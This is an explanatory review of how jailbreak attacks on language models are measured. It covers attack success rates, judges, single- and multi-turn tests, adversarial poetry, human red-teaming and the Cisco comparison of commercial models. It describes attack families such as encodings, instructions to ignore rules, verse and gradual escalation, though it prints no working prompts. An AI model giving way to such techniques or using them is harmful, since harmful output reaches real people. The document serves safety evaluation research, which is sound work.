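# The limits of single-turn jailbreak evaluation: multi-turn attacks, provider default settings and deployment-layer filters

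## What a jailbreak test measures and what sets its scope

A large language model, the program behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT, produces text in reply to what a user types. Developers train these models to refuse to help with certain tasks, such as building weapons or breaking into computers. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to help anyway. Companies and academic researchers test how often jailbreaks work and mostly report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that a judge counted as successful.

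Many published tests use the simplest design available, in which the tester sends the model one prompt for each harmful request, under the provider's default settings, and records one response. A real attacker can continue the conversation, and may face a model that runs with other settings, sits behind filters or has access to tools. How far the test results apply to those situations depends on what the reported percentage measures.

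### How developers train a model to refuse

Pre-training teaches a model to predict text but gives it no policy on what to decline, so developers add one later. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI does this. Each safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has a written specification of which outputs are safe. In the first of two stages, supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI gives a model the prompt, the specification and an instruction to consult it. OpenAI records the model's reasoning and answers, discards the unsafe answers, and uses the rest as training examples. The specification is removed from the prompts in these examples, so the model has to learn the policy well enough to apply it from memory. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses,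 other models score them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Until GPT-5, OpenAI's scores in that second stage depended on whether the model had correctly complied or refused. Yuan and colleagues show the weakness of this approach with o3, an earlier OpenAI model. They gave it two prompts that asked for the same technical figures about igniting fireworks material from a distance. One was worded like an engineering exercise and the other like a plain request for help lighting it. o3 answered the engineering version in full and refused the other.

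OpenAI changed the reward for GPT-5 to the product of a response's safety and helpfulness scores, each between 0 and 1. An unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a bare "I can't help with that" gets little because it is unhelpful. A model trained this way can answer a borderline question in general terms and leave out the dangerous detail, which OpenAI calls a safe-completion. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on a related technique, describes a growing line of research that is also moving from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives.

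The change complicates testing. A flat refusal is easy to recognise, but when a model gives a partial answer, someone has to decide how much detail is too much, and two careful people may disagree.

### From a harmful request to a percentage

A jailbreak test starts with a list of requests the model should not help with. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 requests from AdvBench, and *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses 159 from HarmBench; both sources are public collections. The tester then alters each request with an attack. Some attacks translate the request into a language that is rare online. Others place it in a fictional story or a persuasive argument, use automated search to find a string of characters that makes compliance more likely, or have a second model rewrite the request repeatedly. The tester sends the altered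 request to the target model and saves the response.

The next component is the judge, which may be a person, a program that looks for stock refusal phrases, a trained classifier, or another language model with scoring instructions. The choice of judge can greatly change the score. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, one family of attacks scored 96.0% with a phrase-matching judge and 2.7% with a language model that looked for specific and convincing answers.

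Finally the tester adds up the labels, and here the name "attack success rate" misleads. It suggests a fraction of attacks. As Nguyen and colleagues define it, the common version is a fraction of goals, a goal being one harmful request on the list. For n goals, with up to K responses to each,

ASR = (number of goals with at least one response judged successful) ÷ n

Counting goals and counting responses give the same attack success rate (ASR) when K, the number of responses sampled per goal, is 1. If K is 100 and the tester counts goals, a goal that drew 99 refusals and one harmful answer counts as a full success. A reader who sees only "ASR 40%" cannot tell what K was or whether the tester counted goals or responses.

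### One request through a deployed system

The procedure above involves a model and a judge, but a request to a commercial product passes through more stages. Suppose a person asks a chat app which household cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Safeguards should let this question through because it is harmless and most safety leaflets answer it, even though it touches on toxic gas. The order of stages below is schematic, and products differ.

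The app first combines the question with any earlier messages in the conversation and a system prompt, which holds standing instructions from the company or whoever built the product. It also sends settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. An input filter, a separate component that is often a small classifier or a list of blocked terms, then inspects the question. It could block the request, but here it lets the question pass. The model's refusal training shapes its answer, which names the combinations and warns against them. An output filter inspects the answer, finds a safety warning, and lets the answer reach the user.

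A company can also monitor use after a conversation ends, by analysing stored conversations or combining signals from several of them. One question about cleaning products would not stand out, but an account that returned every day with more specific questions about toxic gas might look suspicious, and the company could restrict or close it.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before the company released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra, lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and "offline detection and threat disruption" among its safeguards. Some of the classifiers work on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text, so they are not clearly input filters or output filters. Accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk get a more conservative model, which refuses a broader range of cyber requests. An overview of safeguards that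 OpenAI issued in October 2025 also lists blocklists and public reports on enforcement actions. OpenAI warns that its safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work by mistake.

A bare-model test covers one stage of this process. The tester sends a prompt to the model without the product's instructions or an input filter, and passes the raw response straight to the judge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, states that its jailbreak tests attack the main model without the safeguards OpenAI uses in production, and that the results measure "one layer of robustness in our safety stack". When the model gives a harmful answer in such a test, the result doesn't show whether a filter would have caught it in the product.

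Outside testers usually reach a commercial model through its API, the interface that lets other programs call it. They cannot assume that they are testing the bare model, because an API can have layers of its own. For example, OpenAI runs a monitor on Astra that looks for unauthorised actions when the model uses tools. In ChatGPT a user may be able to review a paused action, but on the API the task stops.

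### The quantity behind the percentage

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) use a distinction from statistics to formalize what an ASR represents. An estimate is a number computed from a sample, and an estimand is the unknown quantity it is meant to approximate. An ASR is an estimate, and the group objects that authors often don't state the estimand.

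To state it, they start with a threat model, which has three components.

- Success criteria, written s, settle whether a given response to a given harmful request really counts as undesirable behaviour.
- A goal distribution, D, says which harmful requests are of interest and how much weight each one carries.
- Conditions, C, cover the attacker's constraints, resources and information, for instance whether the attacker can practise on the target itself or has to prepare on some other model.

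Then there is the target, L. Given a prompt P, it returns a response L(P; φ), where φ stands for its configuration parameters: system prompt, temperature, limit on response length and so on. For the plainest test, which sends each harmful request unaltered and collects one response, the estimand is

α = Pr[ s( L(P; φ); P ) = 1 ], with P drawn from D

Chouldechova and colleagues call α the attack success probability. It is the probability that a harmful request, drawn at random from the goals of interest and put once to the target under settings φ, gets a response that truly meets the success criteria. In a jailbreak, the target receives an altered prompt τ(P) instead of P, and the conditions C govern how the attacker may construct τ. Changing s, D, C, L or φ makes α a different quantity, even though the published number will still be labelled ASR.

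Testers don't observe s or D directly, so they use a judge in place of the success criteria and a finite list of requests in place of the distribution of goals. The list can be a poor substitute. Chu and colleagues reported an ASR above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the category "Political Activities" and presented it as a failure to enforce OpenAI's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests from this category against the policy text that was probably in force at the time. They found one request that would clearly violate the policy if the model complied, seven that were borderline, and two that clearly would not violate it. Even if the ASR was calculated correctly, it is hard to read it as a rate of policy violations.

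Test conditions can also differ between models in ways that are easy to miss. For one set of tests in the Astra system card, OpenAI used a fixed collection of adversarial prompts from attacker models that it had instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Older models refuse fewer of these prompts than Astra does, which OpenAI says is expected. The attacks were designed for those older models or their close relatives, not for Astra, so part of the gap may reflect that difference rather than Astra's robustness. OpenAI did take half the prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data, to guard against a model doing well only against attackers it had trained on.

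Chouldechova and colleagues also collected quantities that different jailbreak papers all report as ASR. Four of them, in plain words:

| Quantity | The question it answers |
|---|---|
| One-shot | How often does a single response to a harmful request count as a success? |
| Top 1 of K responses | How often does at least one of K responses to the same request succeed? |
| Top 1 over configurations | How often does a request succeed under at least one of several settings of the target? |
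| Best single attack | If the attacker must use one reusable attack for every request, how often does the best one succeed? |

Apart from the one-shot figure, these generally rise as the tester adds more responses, settings or attacks to choose from.

A hypothetical example shows how comparing such numbers can mislead. Two teams test the same model on the same 100 harmful goals, using a judge that makes no errors. The first team sends one prompt per goal to the bare model at default settings, gets harmful answers for 12 goals, and reports an ASR of 12%. The second team tests the finished product in conversations of up to six messages. The model writes harmful answers for 30 goals, but an output filter blocks 25 of those answers, so the team reports an ASR of 5%.

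Both teams counted correctly, but they measured different things. The 12% is how often the model produces harmful text in response to one prompt. The 5% is how often an attacker who converses with the product obtains harmful text. Both teams tested the same model, and it produced harmful text for two and a half times as many goals in conversation as it did with single prompts. Someone who sees only the two percentages could easily conclude that conversation is the weaker attack, or that the second team had a safer model. Testing ten thousand goals would make each figure more precise but would not bring them closer together. Chouldechova and colleagues draw a parallel with medicine, where nobody would accept a comparison of two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, however many patients took part.

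Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran nine versions of one attack against the open model Mistral-7B, using the same 100 requests and the same judge. The best version succeeded on 69% of requests and the average version on 39.7%, while 88% of requests succeeded with at least one version. An abstract could report any of these three figures as the attack's success rate against Mistral-7B. Maple and colleagues regard the usual single figure as incomplete rather than wrong, which seems right. They varied the attacker's setup but not the target's settings.

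### Turns, settings and layers

Three choices about scope do most to separate the simple test from the situations an attacker may actually face.

The number of turns is one of the things that set a jailbreak test's scope. In a single-turn test, the attacker sends one prompt and gets one response. Zhang and colleagues write the multi-turn case as r_t = M(q_t | H_{t−1}), where the model's response at turn t depends on the attacker's latest message q_t and the history H_{t−1} of all earlier messages and replies. After each reply, the attacker can carry on, rephrase, go back to an earlier point or give up, so the result depends on the attempt budget, meaning the turns, retries, restarts and strategies that the tester allows before recording a failure. The judge may also have to read the full conversation, because each message can look harmless on its own.

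One of the political requests, for policy proposals for a candidate's campaign, is a mild example of how the number of turns can change a verdict. The model Llama 3 replied by asking for more details, which is not a violation in a single-turn test. Chouldechova and colleagues thought the reply suggested that a violation would follow if the user supplied the details, but the test ended before the user could do so.

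Another choice is φ, the target's settings, and it matters who controls them. A provider picks a default. A business that builds on the model may choose hardened settings, such as a protective system prompt or stricter safety thresholds. An attacker may also be able to change some settings, which Chouldechova and colleagues count as a form of jailbreaking in itself. It also matters whose default a test uses, because the software that runs a model can set its own. Nguyen and colleagues ran two of their three models at a temperature of 0.8 because that is the default in Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own computer. Another program could apply a different default to the same model.

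The remaining choice is whether to test the bare model or the complete product with its filters. L in the formalism above can stand for either. The choice changes what counts as a success, because a harmful answer that a filter blocks is a successful attack on the model but a failed attack on the product.

Monitoring and account action also affect the attacker. Someone who loses an account after the third suspicious message gets fewer attempts than someone who can keep trying, so anyone testing the whole product has to report what happens to the attacker's account as well as to the text.

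## The case for testing the model alone with single prompts

Jailbreak tests can differ in so many ways that one sensible response is to hold almost everything fixed. A tester who sends the bare model one prompt per request, at default settings, learns little about conversations or filters but is much more likely to be able to explain why a score changed. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) defend single-turn testing on these grounds in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, written for MLCommons, a non-profit association that develops industry benchmarks for AI. They accept that multi-turn attacks are an important real-world threat, but exclude them because a conversation depends on its history and on an attacker who adapts, which makes attacks harder to label and conditions harder to control.

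Single prompts let a tester give two models identical text. In a conversation, the tester can open with the same message to both, but the attacker's next message depends on the reply, so the two tests differ from the second turn onwards. Testing the model alone also helps separate changes to the model from changes to its filters. If a product gives fewer harmful answers than it did last month, an outsider can't tell from the product whether the company improved the model or tightened a filter, but a test without the filters can show whether the model changed.

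Fixed prompts also take little work to run, since each needs one response and one judgement. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) ran both kinds of test on 15 commercial models for the technology company Cisco. They sent 2,006 single prompts to each model but held only 1,456 conversations in total, fewer than 100 per model. A developer can reuse the same single prompts before every release to find requests that the old model refused and the new one answers. Single prompts can also be the harder test. All three Amazon Nova models in the Cisco study failed more often on them than in conversations.

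The argument is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A person who runs one on their own hardware can leave out every filter and monitor. For that person the bare model is the deployed system, and the developer cannot add a safeguard to copies already downloaded.

### HarmBench and AILuminate

In early 2024 researchers had many attacks but no good way to rank them. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) found at least nine different evaluation setups in earlier papers on automated attacks. Those papers had overlooked the limit on how much text the target model could write before its output was judged. With the phrase-matching judges then in use, this limit alone could change the attack success rate by up to 30%.

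HarmBench set the limit at 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and removed randomness from the target's choice of words. It covers 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving images. For most behaviours, the judge is a version of the open model Llama 2 13B that Mazeika and colleagues trained for the task. It counts an attack as successful if the target carried out the behaviour or clearly tried to, so a malicious program that doesn't run still counts. This separates refusal from competence, because otherwise a weak model could look safe merely by being bad at the task.

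Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models, 24 of them open. Every model did badly against at least one attack, but none of the attacks worked well on all the models. Size made no consistent difference to robustness within a family of models, but robustness varied widely between families, which suggested that training data and methods mattered more than size. This would have been very hard to see by comparing products with different filters. They also used the benchmark to develop a defence, retraining a small model against a pool of attacks that they kept updating. GCG, which searches automatically for effective attack strings, succeeded 5.9% of the time against the retrained model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat. The gain was smaller on attacks unlike those used in training.

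A single-turn test can still involve a determined attacker. GCG needed about 20 minutes on a data-centre chip to produce one prompt for a small model, because it repeatedly adjusted the text against the target before submitting a final version. Single-turn testing takes little compute when the prompts already exist, but much more when the tester optimises a new one for each target.

The models in HarmBench are long out of date, but HarmBench is still a reference point. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) highlights the framework's clearly specified threat model and reproducible scoring.

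MLCommons built AILuminate as a general safety benchmark for chatbots. Version 1.0 covers 12 categories of hazard, from violent crime to bad medical advice (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILUMINATE*, 2025). A group of specially trained language models judges the responses, people check a small percentage of the labels, and the system gets one of five grades from Poor to Excellent. Developers can practise on some of the prompts, while MLCommons keeps others hidden. The hidden prompts help the benchmark track progress, since a developer who trained on the test prompts could raise a grade without making the model much safer. Ghosh and colleagues chose single prompt-response pairs to assess immediate hazards precisely, and acknowledge that the test doesn't cover hazards that build up over a long dialogue.

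AILuminate uses single-turn prompts, but it grades a "system under test" through its ordinary interface. That system includes whatever the provider has put behind the interface, so AILuminate is not strictly a test of the model alone.

*AILuminate Security*, by Goel, Parrish and colleagues, introduced a jailbreak version of AILuminate, numbered 0.5. The tester runs AILuminate's ordinary prompts, then applies known jailbreak techniques to them and runs the altered prompts on the same system. The Resilience Gap is the difference in the share of acceptable responses between the two rounds. Because the same judge scores both rounds, the attack is the most likely explanation for a drop.

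MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* gives results for 39 anonymised systems. Under attack, 35 of them received a lower grade than for ordinary prompts, with 29 falling by one grade and six by two. None received a grade above Good. MLCommons cautioned that the judge's error rates were not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions, and planned a full version 1.0 for the first quarter of 2026.

The latest release is instead version 0.7, from February 2026, which contains no scores. MLCommons (2026) states outright that it "is not a Benchmark release". It offers a method and a classification of single-turn attacks into four families:

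- changes of wording that keep the meaning of the request
- encodings and formats that disguise it
- open instructions to ignore the rules or play an unrestricted character
- arrangements of harmless and harmful material within one prompt

Every prompt belongs to exactly one category, so a future benchmark can report each kind of attack separately and avoid overrepresenting the most famous ones. Maple and colleagues held back scores because a judge may be accurate on one kind of attack and inaccurate on another, and average accuracy hides the difference. Fixing the prompts and the number of turns removes a lot of noise, but the judge's errors remain even in this design, which is perhaps the most carefully controlled single-turn one.

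### The adversarial poetry study

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) used this kind of paired test to study the narrow question of whether models refuse a harmful request less often when it is written as a poem. They tested 25 models from nine providers. In their threat model, the attacker can only send a single text.

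The researchers began with 20 handwritten poems in English and Italian, each a short scene ending in an explicit instruction. Eight concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards, six concerned cyberattacks, and the rest dealt with manipulation and loss of control over AI. To test verse on a larger set of requests, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 turn 1,200 AILuminate prompts into poems. They gave it five of the handwritten poems as examples of style and told it to preserve each request without adding to the harmful content. Every model tested then received the original and verse versions of each prompt once, which produced about 60,000 responses.

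Three open-weight models judged the responses, and a response counted as unsafe if at least two of them labelled it unsafe. Unsafe responses included willing engagement with a harmful request as well as working instructions, so the ASR is not a rate of usable harmful answers. Five people supplied 2,100 labels for 600 of the responses. Bisconti and colleagues report strong agreement between people and judges but give no coefficient. They also state in their introduction that people checked 5% of the responses, but 600 is about 1% of the total. All three judges were also among the 25 models under test, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, had written the verse. Majority voting limits a judge's effect on its own score, but using judges that were not under test would have been cleaner.

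The average ASR on the handwritten poems was 62%. On the benchmark prompts it was 8.08% in the original prose and 43.07% in verse. The averages conceal a very wide spread:

| Model | 20 handwritten poems | 1,200 prompts, prose | 1,200 prompts, verse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 10.15% | 66.73% |
| DeepSeek Chat V3.1 | 95% | 8.81% | 76.71% |
| Qwen3-Max | 90% | 2.93% | 55.44% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70% | 5.14% | 43.44% |
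| GPT-5 | 10% | 1.10% | 6.14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 2.27% | 0.60% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0% | 0.82% | 1.47% |
| All 25 models | 62% | 8.08% | 43.07% |

These figures come from the study's tables, which are safer to rely on than its text. For example, the text gives Anthropic's Claude models an ASR of 45–55% on the handwritten poems, while the table lists 10%, 35% and 45%. According to the introduction, verse raises the ASR to up to three times the prose rate, but in the tables the average rises more than fivefold and Qwen3-Max's rises about nineteenfold.

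The 62% figure is more striking, but it is weaker evidence. The tables contain no score for the same 20 requests in prose, so it's unclear how much of the 62% is due to the verse. Each of the 20 poems also moves a model's score by five percentage points. GPT-5's 10% represents two poems, and a standard 95% confidence interval around it would run from roughly 3% to 30% even if the poems were a random sample, which they were not.

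Bisconti and colleagues suggest that smaller models are better at resisting jailbreaks written as poems. They cite the GPT-5 family, in which the nano, mini and full versions gave unsafe answers to zero, one and two of the handwritten poems. The larger set puts those three in the same order, but it reverses the order for OpenAI's two open-weight models, with 23.26% for the smaller gpt-oss-20b and 8.94% for gpt-oss-120b. The poetry data therefore don't seem to establish a link between size and robustness, and HarmBench had found none either.

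The comparison of 1,200 prompts in prose and verse is much stronger, and shows what a controlled single-turn test can do. The model, settings, judges and underlying request stay the same, and the ASR rises by 35 percentage points on average. Some doubt remains about whether only the style changed. The researchers discarded the poems that no longer fitted their hazard category, fewer than 1% of the total, and accept that putting a request into verse shifts its meaning slightly. They also don't know whether metaphor, metre or the story around the request causes the increase.

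"Universal" in the title needs some qualification. Verse raised the attack success rate for 24 of the 25 models on the larger set but slightly lowered it for Claude Haiku 4.5. No handwritten poem worked on every model, and the two most successful each got unsafe answers from 21 of the 25.

Shared prompts also don't make results from different teams comparable. Bisconti and colleagues report a baseline ASR of 8.08% and cite 20.11% from MLCommons, which used its own judges. They take the gap as a sign that their labelling is conservative and their scores are probably a lower bound. That conclusion looks too confident, because they also warn that language-model judges often mark harmless replies as unsafe.

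Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test conversations, hardened settings, downstream filters, retrieval or agents, and that the additional layers in a real product could reduce the effect of poetry or amplify it. They queried each model through its standard interface at the provider's default safety settings, so the commercial models may not have been strictly bare.

### What a success or a failure establishes

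One successful jailbreak is enough to prove that a model has a weakness. If Gemini 2.5 Pro gives a harmful answer to a poem, and the judge has labelled it correctly, then that version of the model, at those settings, can be made to produce that answer with one prompt. A thousand later refusals would show only that the weakness is rare. The proof applies only to the tested configuration, and another system prompt or a newer version might remove the weakness.

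A tester learns much less from a refusal. GPT-5 nano gave no unsafe answers to the 20 handwritten poems, but if the poems were independent draws, a model that answered 14% of such poems unsafely would still give no unsafe answers to 20 of them about one time in twenty. In a larger test, GPT-5 nano gave unsafe answers to 1.47% of the 1,200 machine-written poems, or about 18 of them. That rate is very low for someone with a single attempt, but someone who can keep trying has a better chance. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeded. Real attempts are not independent, and a person who learns from each refusal may need fewer of them.

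The result for a bare model does put a limit on some products. Suppose a company adds a filter that can only block, meaning that the user receives either the model's own response or a notice that the filter has stopped it. Any harmful answer that reaches the user must then have come from the model. For every prompt x, with the same model and settings,

Pr[ the product gives a harmful answer to x ] ≤ Pr[ the bare model gives a harmful answer to x ]

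If a product adds only a blocking filter to a model, any attack that succeeds against the product also succeeds against the model alone. Training the model to withstand an attack therefore protects every such product, which is a strong reason to test the model by itself.

An attacker's success rate against the product can exceed the bare model's ASR. For example, a test might use a fixed set of 1,000 prompts, one for each harmful goal. The bare model gives harmful answers to 20 of them, an ASR of 2%, and the filter blocks all 20, so the product's ASR is 0%. An attacker then pursues the same 1,000 goals but rewrites the request after each refusal, and for 300 goals eventually finds wording that gets past both the model and the filter. The attacker's success rate is 30%, fifteen times the bare model's ASR. The inequality still holds, because the 300 successful prompts would also have worked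 on the bare model but weren't in the test set.

The 2% is therefore an upper bound only for those 1,000 prompts. To set an upper bound on an adaptive attacker's success rate, the tester would need to know how often an equally capable attacker with the same attempt budget succeeds against the bare model. Attacks that optimise each prompt against the target, as some in HarmBench do, come closer to this than a stored list of prompts, but their results still cover only those particular methods.

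The inequality also depends on the filter doing nothing except block. A product that adds a system prompt, retrieves documents or gives the model tools changes what the model reads and can do, so it may produce harmful output that the bare model would not have produced from the same prompt. Even a filter that only blocks can break the inequality in a conversation if its block notice becomes part of the history, because the model then reads text on the next turn that was absent from the bare-model test.

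## The case for testing whole conversations

Researchers who favour multi-turn tests argue that attackers send another message when a chatbot refuses a request, so a test that stops after one reply leaves out most of the attack. Conley and Chang write that multi-turn evaluation matters because "it is where attackers operate". In *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), Anthropic drew on its own experience to advise other developers, including on longer conversations. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company's reason, which is that people extract harmful information "through gradual escalation", so a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth.

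A tester could imitate some of an attacker's persistence by sending many single prompts. But an attacker can also spread a harmful purpose over several messages that each look harmless. Separate prompts, however many the tester sends, won't reveal harm that only shows in the conversation as a whole.

### How a conversation can weaken a refusal

Business Standard describes an example from Anthropic's recommendations in which a user planning a romance scam gradually presents it as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. A well-meaning relative could have asked any one of the user's questions, but together they suggest someone looking for vulnerable people to target.

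A model can miss this because it bases each reply on the whole conversation, including what earlier messages suggest about the user's intent. After several friendly messages about dating, another question about dating looks just as friendly. If the model has already accepted a premise or answered part of a request, the next step also departs less from the existing text than the full request would have at the start.

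Training may make this worse. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, point out that developers often train refusals on short, single-turn conversations, so a long conversation is unlike the examples from which the model learned to refuse. They also cite research that calls refusal training "only a few tokens deep", meaning it mostly affects the first few words of a reply. They offer this as a possible explanation but did not test it directly. One of the defences they broke, DERTA, had trained a model to refuse later in its reply too, so deeper training of that kind was not enough by itself.

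### Human testers against four defences

By mid-2024, researchers had published several defences that held existing automated attacks to success rates near zero. Li and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, a company that tests models for AI developers, studied whether people could break four such defences in conversation. They used 240 harmful behaviours from HarmBench and applied each defence to the small open model Llama 3 8B Instruct, without any separate filter.

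The testers worked in a chat window like ChatGPT's. They could not see the model's internal workings or write the start of its reply, but they could switch between three temperature settings. Most had already tested at least three leading language models before release.

One tester had up to 30 minutes to get the model to carry out a behaviour. If the answer was only partly harmful, a second tester started from scratch, without seeing the first attempt. If a reviewer rejected a claimed success, a third tester could try. A jailbreak counted only after another person and then GPT-4o had accepted it.

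Li and colleagues also ran six automated single-turn attacks against the three defences whose weights were public, and counted an automated success on a behaviour if any of the six worked. The human testers still had a higher ASR on all three, by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points. The fourth defence, CYGNET, was closed, and its developers had reported a 0% ASR for every attack they tried. The human testers succeeded against it on 169 of the 240 behaviours (70.4%).

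The two methods also ranked the defences differently. CYGNET resisted automated attacks better than a related defence called RR, but human testers broke CYGNET more easily. This reversal makes automated results harder to correct than if human testing had raised every score by a similar amount. The evidence for it is a little weaker than it looks, because CYGNET's automated scores came from its developers' paper and not from the same experiment.

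Successful attacks took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence. Li and colleagues point out that a real attacker could spend much longer, and would probably care about a few harmful tasks rather than 240 different ones.

Li and colleagues also tested RMU, a method that tries to remove hazardous knowledge from a model instead of teaching it to refuse. On 43 questions about biology that could help someone cause harm, the human testers' success rate in recovering answers was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of all six automated attacks combined. The testers had no time limit per question in this part and spent 240 hours on it in total. They lacked technical experience in biosecurity, which the researchers suspect attackers may need to do well on these questions.

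The gaps may not be due to conversation alone, and Li and colleagues warn against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison. The human attacks were carried out by people rather than programs, used several messages rather than one, allowed the temperature to vary, and were limited by working time rather than by a number of computing steps. The scoring procedure also differed slightly.

Of the successful HarmBench attacks, 91.62% used more than one turn. Some of these may not have needed more than one, because the testers could write as many messages as they liked. Li and colleagues suggest a further experiment that limits people to a single turn, which would help separate the testers' skill from the effect of the conversation. Their study does show that a score near zero against the automated attacks of 2024 did not guarantee that a person would fail.

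### Cisco's comparison of 15 closed models

The defences in the Scale AI study were research projects built on one small model. Conley and Chang's study, from May 2026, tested commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, without product instructions or content filters. Across all the models, it includes 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations. In the conversations, the attacker could adapt to the model's replies.

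Most of the large differences ran in the direction that advocates of multi-turn testing would predict, but not all of them:

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
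| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |

GPT-5.4's rate rose ninefold and Gemini 3 Pro's fourfold. Grok's multi-turn rate was the highest, although it fell to 43.47% with reasoning mode on. The five Claude models had single-turn rates of 2.19% to 3.64% and multi-turn rates of 11.16% to 16.20%.

On single prompts, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite failed about twelve times as often as GPT-5.4. On multi-turn attacks, GPT-5.4 failed about three times as often as Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest rate of the 15 models. A company choosing between the two could pick the wrong one for the attacks that matter to it if it saw only one column of the table.

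The lower multi-turn success rate in the Nova results complicates the simple case for testing whole conversations. An attacker who can send several messages can always begin with the best single prompt available. If both tests used the same requests and attacks, and counted the share of requests that eventually succeeded, the multi-turn rate should not be lower, apart from random variation. The tests must therefore have differed in their requests, attacks or scoring.

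The requests in the single prompts and the conversations do seem to have differed. The riskiest types of content among the single prompts were hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, while the highest-scoring categories in the conversations included ones labelled murder, forest exploitation and branded content. The single prompts also included some particularly effective techniques, such as one that Conley and Chang call "Imposter AI", which succeeded 37.50% of the time across all models. The Nova models may be weak against techniques like these and relatively strong against the ones used in conversation. Different content could also account for part of the increases for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, though its effect would have to be very large to explain a rise of 55 points.

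Conley and Chang of Cisco also say that they balanced broad coverage with prompts known to have high success rates, and deliberately made some sensitive categories difficult. The percentages therefore describe how the models did on this collection, not how often people misuse the models or how often a typical harmful request succeeds.

#### What the multi-turn percentage counts

Conley and Chang calculate the multi-turn success rate by dividing successful attacks by all attacks, and an average conversation contained about 4.8 attacks. GPT-5.4's 24.68% is therefore the share of attacks that succeeded. The share of conversations in which an attacker got something harmful may be much higher.

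If each conversation with Claude Opus 4.5 contained the same number of attacks, 4.8, its 11.16% success rate per attack could mean that anywhere from about 11% to about 54% of conversations contained a success. The lower figure assumes that the successes were concentrated in as few conversations as possible, and the higher one that each fell in a different conversation. The same calculation for GPT-5.4 gives a range from 25% to 100%. A company worried about whether a persistent user will eventually succeed would want the per-conversation figure.

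Grouping also affects the margin of error. Conley and Chang use the standard formula for an approximate 95% interval, whose half-width is

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) ÷ N )

where p is the observed ASR and N is the number of attacks. The formula treats each attack as independent. Attacks in the same conversation share a history and perhaps a goal, so one success probably makes another more or less likely, and the true margin may well be larger.

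If GPT-5.4 faced an equal share of the attacks, it received about 466 of them in about 97 conversations. Treating these attacks as independent gives a margin of error of 3.9 percentage points. In the extreme case where all attacks within a conversation have the same outcome, there are only 97 independent results, and the margin grows to 8.6 points. Even with that margin, GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate would be above 16%, far from its 2.74% on single prompts. The eight models with the lowest multi-turn rates, between 7.89% and 16.20%, can't be ranked after the same correction because their intervals all overlap.

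Errors in the labels are harder to check. Conley and Chang used the existing success labels from Cisco's testing process and did not judge the responses again. Their study does not examine the accuracy of those labels or the mix of human and automated review that produced them. If the judge was quicker to label an attack successful in a long conversation than in a single reply, part of the increase would come from the judge.

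Cisco also sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models are unsafe on their own. Conley and Chang disclose their prompt selection and many of the study's limits, and the Nova results don't fit a simple sales message. Still, a replication by a group without that interest would be more convincing, especially if it used the same harmful requests in both tests.

#### Cisco's proposals for reporting

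Conley and Chang want developers and buyers to use both kinds of test, and make three proposals:

- With every model release, publish the multi-turn ASR separately for each family of attack strategies.
- Consider holding a release for review if the ASR rises by more than 3 percentage points on any of the three most successful single-prompt techniques or the three riskiest types of content.
- Review a model by hand before deployment if its single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points.

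Their own data support reporting separate figures for each strategy. They compared five families of strategies, including role-play and Crescendo, a form of gradual escalation. Averaged across all models, the families' success rates ranged only from 20.04% to 29.89%, but within every family the most and least vulnerable models were at least 79 percentage points apart. Role-play worked best on average, but a developer can't infer much from that about which strategy is most dangerous for its own model.

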